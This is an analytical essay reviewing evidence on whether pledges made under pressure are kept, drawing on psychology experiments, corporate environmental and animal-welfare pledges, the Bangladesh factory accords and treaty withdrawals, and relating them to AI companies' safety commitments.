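In *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance*, Freedman (1965) forbade primary-school boys to play with a robot, the most attractive toy in the room. He threatened some of them with severe consequences and told others only mildly that it was wrong. He then left some of the boys alone with the toys, and nearly all of them obeyed. Several weeks later, a different adult let the boys play with whatever they liked. Most of the boys who had been threatened severely now played with the robot, but only about a third of those who had been warned mildly did.

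The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. A severe threat gave a boy an obvious reason to leave the robot alone. A boy who obeyed a mild threat lacked that reason, so he may have decided that he didn't want the robot or that playing with it was wrong. In Kelman's terms, the severe threat produced compliance and the mild one something closer to internalization. The strength of the threat made little difference later when the adult had stayed in the room, which gave both groups an obvious reason to obey.

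This result fits the idea that forced commitments fade, but each group had only about twenty boys, and leaving a toy alone is not the same as keeping a promise. Both groups also faced a demand, so the experiment is better evidence about the difference between heavy and light pressure than between pressure and conviction. If it applied to companies at all, it would favor using the smallest threat that gets them to adopt a safety policy.

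*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) also gives reason to doubt the dissonance explanation. It tested a related effect with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own views after researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one with little choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will change their minds more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed their minds.

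Both groups did end up with different attitudes from people who had written a neutral essay. Arguing for a position seems to have moved people toward it whether or not they felt free to refuse. The replication measured attitudes soon afterwards and didn't involve toys or threats, so it doesn't refute Freedman's result. But it weakens the claim that only freely chosen behavior changes beliefs, and makes it more plausible that staff who begin safety testing because of a scandal will come to think it worthwhile.

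### From players to companies

The selection effect on the Dutch show probably applies to companies too, because it doesn't depend on how individuals feel about lying. Campaigners, like the presenter, may mainly press those who are reluctant. If officials ask a whole industry at once, willing and reluctant companies will make the same promise, as the willing and reluctant B players did. A company's earlier conduct should then be a better predictor of whether it keeps its promise than the fact that it was asked.

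The effects of pressure are harder to apply to AI safety commitments. The presenter could not fine a player who broke a promise, and the partner in Amsterdam could not refuse to deal with B again, but a regulator or a large customer can often impose penalties like these. The experiments therefore test demanded promises when there is almost no penalty for breaking them, which is when they should be weakest. On television the main penalty was public embarrassment, and 41% of the players who promised to share, freely or on request, still grabbed.

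Players in these games also knew the prize before they made a promise, and keeping the promise didn't become more expensive afterward. By contrast, what a company must give up to keep a pause pledge can grow long after it makes the pledge. Larger prizes didn't clearly make lying more common on the Dutch show, but those players knew the stakes when they spoke, so the result doesn't show whether people keep a promise when the stakes rise later.

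The most important difference between these experiments and the corporate case is that the same player always made the promise and decided whether to keep it. If volunteered promises hold because people feel guilty about breaking their word, much of their advantage over demanded promises could disappear when control passes to a new chief executive or to investors who never made the promise. An experiment closer to the corporate case would have one person make the promise, freely or on demand, and another decide whether to keep it.

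## Studies of company pledges outside AI

Companies in older industries have made safety and environmental pledges for decades, and outsiders can sometimes check the results in inspection records or pollution data. The most direct statistical test of whether threats lead to weak pledges comes from enforcement of US air-pollution law.

### Pledges to self-police

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can reduce or waive some penalties under its Audit Policy if a company reports its own violations. In return, the company sets up internal procedures for catching violations and promises, in the words of the Stanford Social Innovation Review, "never to do it again".

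An inspector can easily see whether a facility has such procedures on paper, but not whether anybody takes them seriously. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies follow through. Their sample was US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had pledged to police themselves. They compared changes in these facilities' records after the pledge with changes at similar facilities over the same period.

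The comparison group matters because pollution control was improving anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that violations fell from 10 a year to 6 at the pledging facilities and from 10 to 7 at similar facilities that made no pledge. The pledge could then explain a drop of about one violation a year, not four.

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their pledges if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had pledged without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had a history of poor compliance. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, companies that began policing themselves only when the EPA threatened to punish them did not improve their compliance.

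The result about threats supports the idea that forced promises are weak. Frequent inspection is also pressure, but it had the opposite effect, so whether regulators inspect a company or threaten it seems to matter a good deal.

Short's explanation is partly psychological. She argues that coercion turns a question of honesty into a cat-and-mouse game, and that voluntary regulation can't last without some "motivation to just do the right thing". James Salzman, a law professor who once managed environmental affairs for the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, says audits need senior managers' support, which is more likely if the idea "comes organically than if it comes at gunpoint".

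A simpler explanation is that a threat gives a company a reason to make a pledge but not to keep it, because making the pledge ends the threat. Repeated inspections give the company a reason to keep it. On this view, threats do no harm as long as inspections follow, whereas if Short is right, regulators should avoid threats even when they plan to inspect, because threats damage a motive that regulators need. Under either explanation, threatening companies into signing a pledge and never checking on them is a poor method.

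The result about threats calls for some caution, because the EPA presumably threatens the companies it trusts least. Comparing each facility with its own past helps, but doesn't solve the problem if the threatened facilities were already getting worse.

The study compares pledges made with and without an explicit threat, but some of the companies that weren't threatened may have been no more sincere than those that were. A company that reports itself can get a lower penalty, which gives it a selfish reason to promise better behavior.

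An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), measured pollution as well as conduct. It found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement was clear at facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of it at facilities with bad ones. This fits the game-show experiments, which suggest that past conduct predicts follow-through better than the way a promise came about.

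As with AI companies' promises, a pledge is better evidence of sincerity if it is hard to fake, and Toffel and Short note that most voluntary programs require little from companies. The EPA advertised one waste-reduction program with the line "The amount of time and money you invest is up to you!" The Audit Policy is more demanding because companies report their own violations to a regulator, so it should attract companies that are more serious than those in most programs.

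Regulators rewarded pledgers with clean records by inspecting them less often. Toffel and Short consider this sensible because it frees inspectors to look at worse companies. But if heavy inspection helps make companies keep their pledges, inspecting them less could gradually weaken those pledges. A regulator could avoid this by rewarding companies with lower penalties instead of fewer inspections.

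### Responsible Care

The chemical industry made its best-known pledge, Responsible Care, after a disaster. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association adopted the program and required all its members to join.

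The motive is unusually clear because the association itself said the program was a response to public concerns. King and Lenox add that the companies were worried about their shared reputation. The companies cared about pollution mainly because it damaged that reputation, which a trade association can also protect by trying to influence public opinion.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress once a year, nobody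 outside had to verify the grade, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

To see whether members polluted less, King and Lenox used the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, in which US factories report the toxic chemicals they release. Their data cover 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility would normally release for its size and branch of the industry. They then scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

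Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. This difference is small, since yearly improvement had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

Compared with the years before 1990, non-members cut their toxic emissions faster once Responsible Care began, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members sped up by less than 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, companies that signed the pledge faced somewhat less pressure and had less reason to keep it.

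When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also simply have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed some of these problems. They doubted one of the measures of output behind the earlier result, because a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. To separate the program's effect from that of the kind of company that joins it, they used the circumstances of a company's other plants. If local political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole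 company. But that pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the program.

A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%. The average plant was reducing this pollution by about 6% a year, so the increase offset roughly a year of progress.

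The nuclear industry made a similar promise after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but its program, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a much better reputation. This suggests that promises made after a scandal are not always hollow. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

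The two programs had much the same motive, so enforcement explains the difference between them better than motive does. The nuclear program also involved fewer companies, and regulation had already reduced competition between them, which could also explain the difference. Cost is a less likely explanation for the failure of Responsible Care, since its members could set targets that were as cheap to meet as they liked.

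The promise also outlasted public interest in Bhopal. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at the university where Lenox then worked, that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). So thirteen years after the industry adopted Responsible Care under pressure, the program was still in force and its text had become stricter, but follow-through was weak.

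### Expired emissions targets

Corporate climate targets have numbers and deadlines, which the chemical codes lacked. In a study that *Nature Climate Change* published in 2025, three business-school researchers looked at 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, describe what happened:

- 633 companies reported that they had met their targets.
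- 88 reported that they had failed.
- 320 never reported an outcome, and the researchers call these targets "disappeared".

Only about 12% of the companies that reported an outcome missed their targets, but those that reported none were probably doing worse. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that researchers could check 117 of the 320 disappeared targets against emissions data and found that 63% would have failed. If the same share applied to all 320, the failure rate for the whole sample would be about 28%.

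Finnair shows how a target can disappear. In 2017 the airline said that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from the 2013 level. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention this target but contained two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. A reader who saw only the new targets would have thought the company was becoming more ambitious.

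Companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Eighty-eight companies admitted to CDP, the non-profit that collects this information, that they had missed their targets. The press covered only three of these failures, and none of the 88 companies put out a press release about missing its target. Lu and colleagues found no significant reaction from the stock market and no significant harm to the companies' press coverage or environmental ratings. By contrast, announcing a new target got plenty of coverage and tended to please the agencies that rate companies' environmental records.

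Most companies still reported success, even though nobody was likely to punish them for failing. That could be evidence of conviction, but many of the targets were modest, and the deadline fell in the first year of the pandemic, when many companies' emissions dropped because they were doing less business.

The study doesn't sort companies by why they set their targets, so it doesn't show whether companies that acted under pressure missed their targets more often. Weak enforcement seems to explain why so many could abandon a target without anyone noticing. Companies gain when they announce a target and lose little when they miss it, which would tempt sincere and insincere companies alike.

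Companies have kept setting their own climate targets despite weaker political support, but joint commitments have done worse. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, though many of the targets are at risk.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in 2021 with United Nations backing. Its members promised to align the emissions from their lending and investments with a net-zero economy by 2050. It had nearly 150 member banks at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

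Six of the largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between late December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election but before he took office. ESG Dive (2025) reports that Canada's six largest banks followed and that the departures then spread to Europe. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025), and the banks feared lawsuits.

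The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. It stopped requiring them to align their portfolios with a warming limit of 1.5°C and gave them more freedom to adjust their targets by market, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). Banks kept leaving. In August 2025 the steering group asked members to vote on turning the alliance from a membership organization into a set of guidelines, and the alliance shut down on 3 October.

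New pressure from the other side made membership risky for these banks, whereas the usual theory of forced promises expects the original pressure to fade until the promise is no longer worth keeping. Weakening the promise didn't help, probably because belonging to the group carried legal risk however little the group required. Leaving was also easy, since the banks had signed nothing enforceable.

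An organized commitment may therefore be more fragile than a private one when politics changes, because opponents have a single target to attack. Antitrust law also makes it harder for industry groups to enforce their rules, since a group of competitors that enforces them strictly risks breaking the law. King and Lenox mention this as one reason the chemical association could not readily punish its members. A group that doesn't enforce its rules strictly has the same problem as Responsible Care.

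A bank can leave the alliance and keep its climate targets. Singapore's three banks said they would carry on with their plans after it closed. A bank that believed in its target could have left to avoid a lawsuit, so the list of departures is poor evidence about any one bank's motives. It is better evidence that a commitment can end within a year of becoming harder to keep.

### Cage-free eggs and chicken welfare

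Animal-welfare campaigners have probably won more pledges from companies than any other protest movement. They ask food companies, hotels and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and often campaign publicly against those that refuse. Companies made most of these pledges from 2015 onward, and more than 1,000 were due in 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Some companies may have cared about hens already, but the timing and number of pledges suggest that the campaigns were the main cause.

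*Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of cage-free egg pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before. On the simple theory, many more of these pledges should have failed. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups that run the campaigns.

The 92% figure may slightly overstate how well companies kept their pledges. Campaigners count a pledge as fulfilled when the company announces that it is, and they count a small restaurant chain the same as a giant supermarket. Companies that expected an easy switch may also have chosen earlier deadlines. Even so, 92% is a very good record for promises that companies made mainly because of protests.

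The pledges due in 2025 look worse. The US supermarket chain Kroger missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. The Humane League (2026) found in its latest report on American food manufacturers that most had followed through, but that some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting.

The record is much weaker in Asia. In November 2026, campaigners named ten multinational companies that had promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia. Their statement, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), draws on the companies' own figures.

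| Company | What it measures | Europe or North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHG | Hotels that meet its commitment, 2025 | 99.2% (US) | 0% (Greater China) |
| Marriott | Cage-free share of egg spending at hotels it manages, 2025 | 91% (US) | 59% (Greater China) |
| Unilever | Cage-free share of eggs | 100% (Europe and North America) | 7% (Asia and Oceania, 2023) |

Each row shows one company that made a single worldwide promise. Whatever IHG's motive was, it was the same for its hotels in Chicago and Shanghai, so motive can't explain the gap. The explanation has to be something that varies by region.

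Cost could explain the difference between regions. Cage-free eggs are harder to find in much of Asia, and several of the companies mention supply or feasibility. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most of the businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered. But enforcement also varies by region. Some US states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so part of the American success is compliance with the law. Western customers may also be more likely to hear about a broken promise. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

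The companies that are falling behind have retreated in different ways. Unilever has said it will end its goal of 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. Kraft Heinz now commits only in North America and Europe, and says it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability" of such eggs elsewhere. Sodexo has moved its deadline to as late as 2035 for some countries. Radisson has said it will concentrate on implementation instead of setting more public deadlines where the path isn't clear. All four had the same deadline, and a count of broken promises would treat them alike, but campaigners can still hold a company to a later date if it sets one.

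Campaigners have used the same methods to win a more expensive promise. Under the Better Chicken Commitment, which dates from 2016, companies agree to buy meat from chickens that grow more slowly, have more space and die less painfully. Slower-growing birds need more feed and more time in the barn, which raises the price of every kilogram of meat. This costs a fried-chicken chain far more than better eggs would cost a mayonnaise maker. Switching to slower-growing breeds is the most expensive requirement, and companies have generally reported the least progress on it.

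More than 350 of these commitments fall due in 2026. They should be a good test of how much cost matters, because the campaigners, their methods and many of the companies are the same as for eggs. If far fewer than 92% of companies deliver, cost will explain the shortfall better than motive. Differences in the law may also contribute, since some US states require cage-free eggs but none requires slower-growing breeds.

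### Factory safety in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands responded with two agreements that differed in how outsiders could enforce them.

Before the Rana Plaza factory collapse, trade unions had been offering brands a binding safety agreement. It needed four companies to take effect, and only two, PVH and Tchibo, had signed. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of brands had signed a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Nearly all of them had gone the previous year without signing a similar agreement, which is unusually clear evidence of what companies would have done without pressure.

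The Accord paid for independent inspections and published the results. Brands had to make sure factories could afford repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. If a brand broke its commitments, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

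Walmart, Gap and other North American companies did not want that legal risk. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Unions were not a party to it and could not take a member to arbitration. The Alliance's terms were weaker, but it also paid for inspections, published results and cut off factories that failed to improve.

While both programs were running, the difference in legal force mattered less than one might expect. By the end of 2018, each reported that factories had completed around 90% of the repairs its inspectors had called for, though these are the programs' own figures, and their standards and factories differed. Keeping the promise was also fairly cheap for the brands under either agreement, because they paid capped annual fees and factory owners paid for most of the repairs.

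The difference showed after the original five years. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned. The Accord's brands and unions agreed in June 2017 to an extension that took effect in 2018, although Bangladesh's government and factory owners wanted the program to leave. In 2020 a local body that included the factory owners took over the inspections. The brands and unions signed a new binding agreement in 2021 and renewed it in 2023.

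By then the unions had shown that they would use their rights. In 2016 they began arbitration in The Hague against two brands that they accused of failing to get factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, so other brands had a good idea of what ignoring their obligations might cost.

Both agreements followed the same collapse, so motive can't easily explain why one outlasted the other. Brands chose which one to join, and those willing to accept legal liability may have been more committed from the start. But nearly all of the Accord's signatories had declined to sign before April 2013, so any extra commitment had not been enough by itself to make them sign. The Accord more likely lasted because it gave the unions a permanent place in the agreement and a way to enforce it, which put them in a position to ask for another term as the five years ran out.

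## Treaty withdrawals and treaties kept only on paper

States that regret joining a treaty can leave it or stay and ignore it. Leaving is easier to study because a state normally has to announce its withdrawal and give a date.

### How often states leave

States rarely withdraw from multilateral treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Members had withdrawn from only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945.

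Some of these exits hardly count as broken promises. A state may leave an old labor convention, for example, because it has ratified the new version. But Helfer's figures omit threats to leave, and withdrawal notices that states took back before they had any effect. Older treaties had lost members more often (14% of those from the first five years after the Second World War had), at least partly because states had had more time to leave them.

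International organizations show a similar pattern. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) found 387 withdrawals across 534 organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, with no increase in recent years. States carry out about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave eventually return.

States were more likely to leave if their preferred policies had drifted from those of other members. They were also more likely to leave if they were losing power, because their bargaining position would only get worse. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal, though other political scientists disagree about nationalism. Strict enforcement didn't predict it either, which is encouraging if the worry is that strictly enforced commitments will drive members away.

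Neither dataset records why states joined, so they can't show whether reluctant members leave sooner. But any member's preferences can drift, and even a state that joined out of conviction can easily become an outlier after an election.

Leaving also has drawbacks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that other governments and market analysts may trust a state less after it withdraws. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that the damage is narrower because it is the treaty's other members who resent the withdrawal, and they ratify fewer agreements with the departing state afterwards.

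### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

Most treaties contain a clause that lets a state leave lawfully. Typically, the state writes a short letter, waits for a fixed period, and is then free of future obligations, though it remains responsible for anything it did wrong as a member. Helfer stresses that leaving differs from breaking the treaty, because a state that leaves gives up the seat and vote that a cheating state can keep.

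Most treaty withdrawal clauses don't require a reason. Arms-control treaties often do, but they let the departing state decide whether its reason is sufficient. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, either side could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". A company has much the same power if it can decide for itself when the escape clause in its safety commitment applies.

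Negotiators face a trade-off in deciding how easy a treaty should be to leave. An easy exit attracts more members and may persuade them to promise more, since they can leave if the treaty goes badly. But it tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and other members may invest less in a treaty that could soon collapse. If exit is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may join and cheat.

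A notice period gives a treaty's other members time to persuade a departing state to stay. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The administration won lower costs and cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. Counting withdrawal announcements would misclassify this case as a broken commitment.

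### The Ottawa landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, probably owes more to a public campaign than any other treaty does. In the mid-1990s, UN negotiations had produced only modest limits on mines because every state had to agree. Campaigners wanted a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign one, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 countries did. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had won the Nobel Peace Prize two months earlier.

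Members must never use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Many governments kept doing this costly, physical work long after the campaign was no longer front-page news.

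The treaty also seems to have influenced countries that never joined. The United States never joined, but it used banned mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It made no new ones, and it transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

Five members then left the treaty. The table takes their accession dates from *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), the dates they gave notice from Human Rights Watch (2025), and their exit dates from MAG, a mine-clearance charity.

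| Country | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia and cited the security situation as their reason for leaving. In its notice, published in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia called Russia's war against Ukraine an existential threat to neighboring states and said mines could help restrict an invading force. Finland said in its notice that leaving would let it bring mines back.

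By December 2026 the treaty still had 162 members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and Syria. The withdrawals don't explain it, since none took effect until the last days of 2025.

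### Why the five countries left

If fading public pressure had caused the withdrawals, they would probably have started earlier and been more widespread. Attention to landmines probably peaked in 1997. Finland joined fifteen years later, and no member left until Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for more than three years. The five withdrawals did not go unnoticed either, since Abramson reports that UN officials and many delegations criticized them at the treaty's annual meeting.

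A changed threat explains much better which countries withdrew and when. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, reaches a similar conclusion about Finland. It gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine, but also lists political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic conditions among the causes.

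Elenius (2012), in *The Norm Against Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a master's thesis, examined ten years of Finnish parliamentary debates to find out why Finland had given up cheap and effective mines despite its long border with Russia. The left-wing parties had come to believe that mines were wrong. The right-wing parties mostly had not, but they gave way to a less obvious form of pressure, because other Western countries had joined the mine ban treaty and Finland wanted to belong among them. Elenius concludes that neither group's support would have been enough on its own.

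In Kelman's terms, the left had internalized the ban, and the right had identified with the countries that supported it. The second motive depends on what those countries do. Once Finland's neighbors across the Baltic were leaving together, the wish to fit in was no longer a clear reason to stay. Estonia's defense minister said in March 2025 that the region should decide in solidarity, and that Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, according to Euronews (2025). Leaving the ban without such plans is hard to explain by military need alone. Critics in ReliefWeb think the withdrawals were meant more to show resolve than to add a useful weapon.

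But the Finnish left's conviction didn't last either. Parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the treaty, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*, and a majority that large needed votes from the left. The war seems to have changed the minds of people who had sincerely supported the ban as well as those who had gone along with it.

Norway's case gives some support to the idea that commitments last longer when they come from conviction. Norway also borders Russia, but it hosted the talks that settled the text of the mine ban treaty in 1997, and it has stayed in the treaty. But its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, where mines may be less useful, so Norway also gives up less by staying.

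All five departing countries ratified in 2003 or later, years after the treaty took effect, so reluctant members do seem to have left first. But they were reluctant largely because they border Russia, which is also why they left. Geography could therefore explain why they joined late and left first, even if the pressure to join did nothing to weaken their commitment.

The treaty's withdrawal rule also affected the timing. To stop states from leaving in an emergency, the treaty keeps a member bound until the end of any war it is fighting when its six months' notice runs out. Delval and Rogers argue that the five left while they still lawfully could because they had seen Ukraine's predicament. Ukraine joined in 2005, has used mines against the invasion and cannot withdraw until the war ends. In July 2025 it said it had "suspended" the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does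 not allow suspension.

Some of the treaty's effects have outlasted Finland's membership. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and now plans to buy a million more for €100 million. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland expects to sign contracts by late 2027 and begin production in 2028. So for at least two years after leaving the treaty, Finland will probably be without many of the mines it left to acquire. By contrast, an AI company that drops a pledge to pause training can resume the next day with the same chips.

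### Climate agreements

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 and promised that its greenhouse gas emissions would average 6% below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. By 2009 they were about 17% above that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol, saying that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign emissions credits. He also complained that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended.

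Measured in years, Canada's commitment to the Kyoto Protocol lasted a decade, but Canada never came close to doing what it had promised. It withdrew lawfully just before it would probably have been in breach.

Canada's motives for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol were mixed. Eddie Goldenberg, a senior aide to the prime minister who ratified it, said in 2007 that the government had not been ready to carry it out and had hoped ratification would galvanize public opinion. His account suggests that the government was trying to build public support more than it was yielding to public pressure. A different party, which had always opposed Kyoto, won the 2006 election.

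The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. President Obama joined in 2016 without asking the Senate, where he could not have won the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but members could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost re-election. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired by then, so that exit took only a year.

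The long notice period helped keep the first US absence from the Paris Agreement to just 107 days. It did much less to ensure that the United States carried out the agreement, because Trump had said in 2017 that the country would stop implementing it at once.

The United States had no single view of the Paris agreement, because Obama and Biden believed in it and Trump didn't. Even a president's sincere promise may last only until the next president takes office, particularly if the country joined in a way that is easy to reverse.

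### Arms-control treaties

Two of the most important arms-control treaties have ended. Governments usually make such treaties for their own security, so we would expect them to last if self-interest is a better foundation than protest.

The 1972 ABM Treaty restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Each side feared an expensive race in which the other would answer every new defense with more missiles. Americans who lived near proposed sites had protested in the late 1960s, but the strategic reasons for the treaty were probably more important. For most of the next thirty years, the United States gave up little by keeping the treaty. In 1976 it shut down the one site it was allowed because the site wasn't worth running. By 2001 the Bush administration wanted defenses against smaller states such as North Korea. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal that December,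 and the treaty ended in June 2002.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Public pressure played a larger part in this treaty, since huge crowds had marched against the missiles in western Europe in the early 1980s, but historians still disagree about how much the marches influenced the result. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. Inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and its officials also complained that China was free to build the banned missiles.

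Both treaties lasted about three decades, a good record by most standards and longer than any of the five departing countries spent in the Ottawa Convention. But comparing lifespans puts two-party treaties at a disadvantage, because either party can end the treaty by leaving. If every party to every treaty had a 1% chance of leaving each year (an invented figure), a two-party treaty would have about a 45% chance of ending within thirty years. A treaty with 160 members would lose about a quarter of them in that time and still exist.

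The end of the ABM and INF treaties suggests that a commitment isn't safe just because nobody forced it, but it doesn't show that self-interested commitments are especially fragile. The interests behind these treaties changed, much as Finland's did. Conviction is different from self-interest, and a government with a moral objection to a weapon might have kept its word. But Finland's left-wing parties had that objection, and most of the other governments that share it have never faced a comparable threat.

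### Membership without compliance

Countries seldom withdraw from human-rights treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN said it could do so only if every other party agreed. North Korea therefore remains a party, even though it denies its citizens the free speech and fair trials that the treaty guarantees.

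Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) is the best-known attempt to measure how common such cases are. She compared the records of 166 countries over about forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. She scored each country on torture from one to five, using the US State Department's annual reports. After allowing for differences such as wealth, war and democracy, she found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than non-members, and several whose members seemed to behave worse. Full democracies did somewhat better.

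Hathaway suggested that a government gets credit as soon as it ratifies a treaty, while hardly anyone checks what it does next. Ratifying may even reduce the pressure for real change, as companies' voluntary programs can.

Her later work found that democracies with bad human rights records were less likely to ratify than those with good ones, while among dictatorships a bad record made little difference. Democracies have courts and opposition parties that might enforce the treaty, so a government that tortures people has reason to stay out. A dictator can sign without expecting consequences. Enforcement therefore affects which governments ratify as well as which ones comply.

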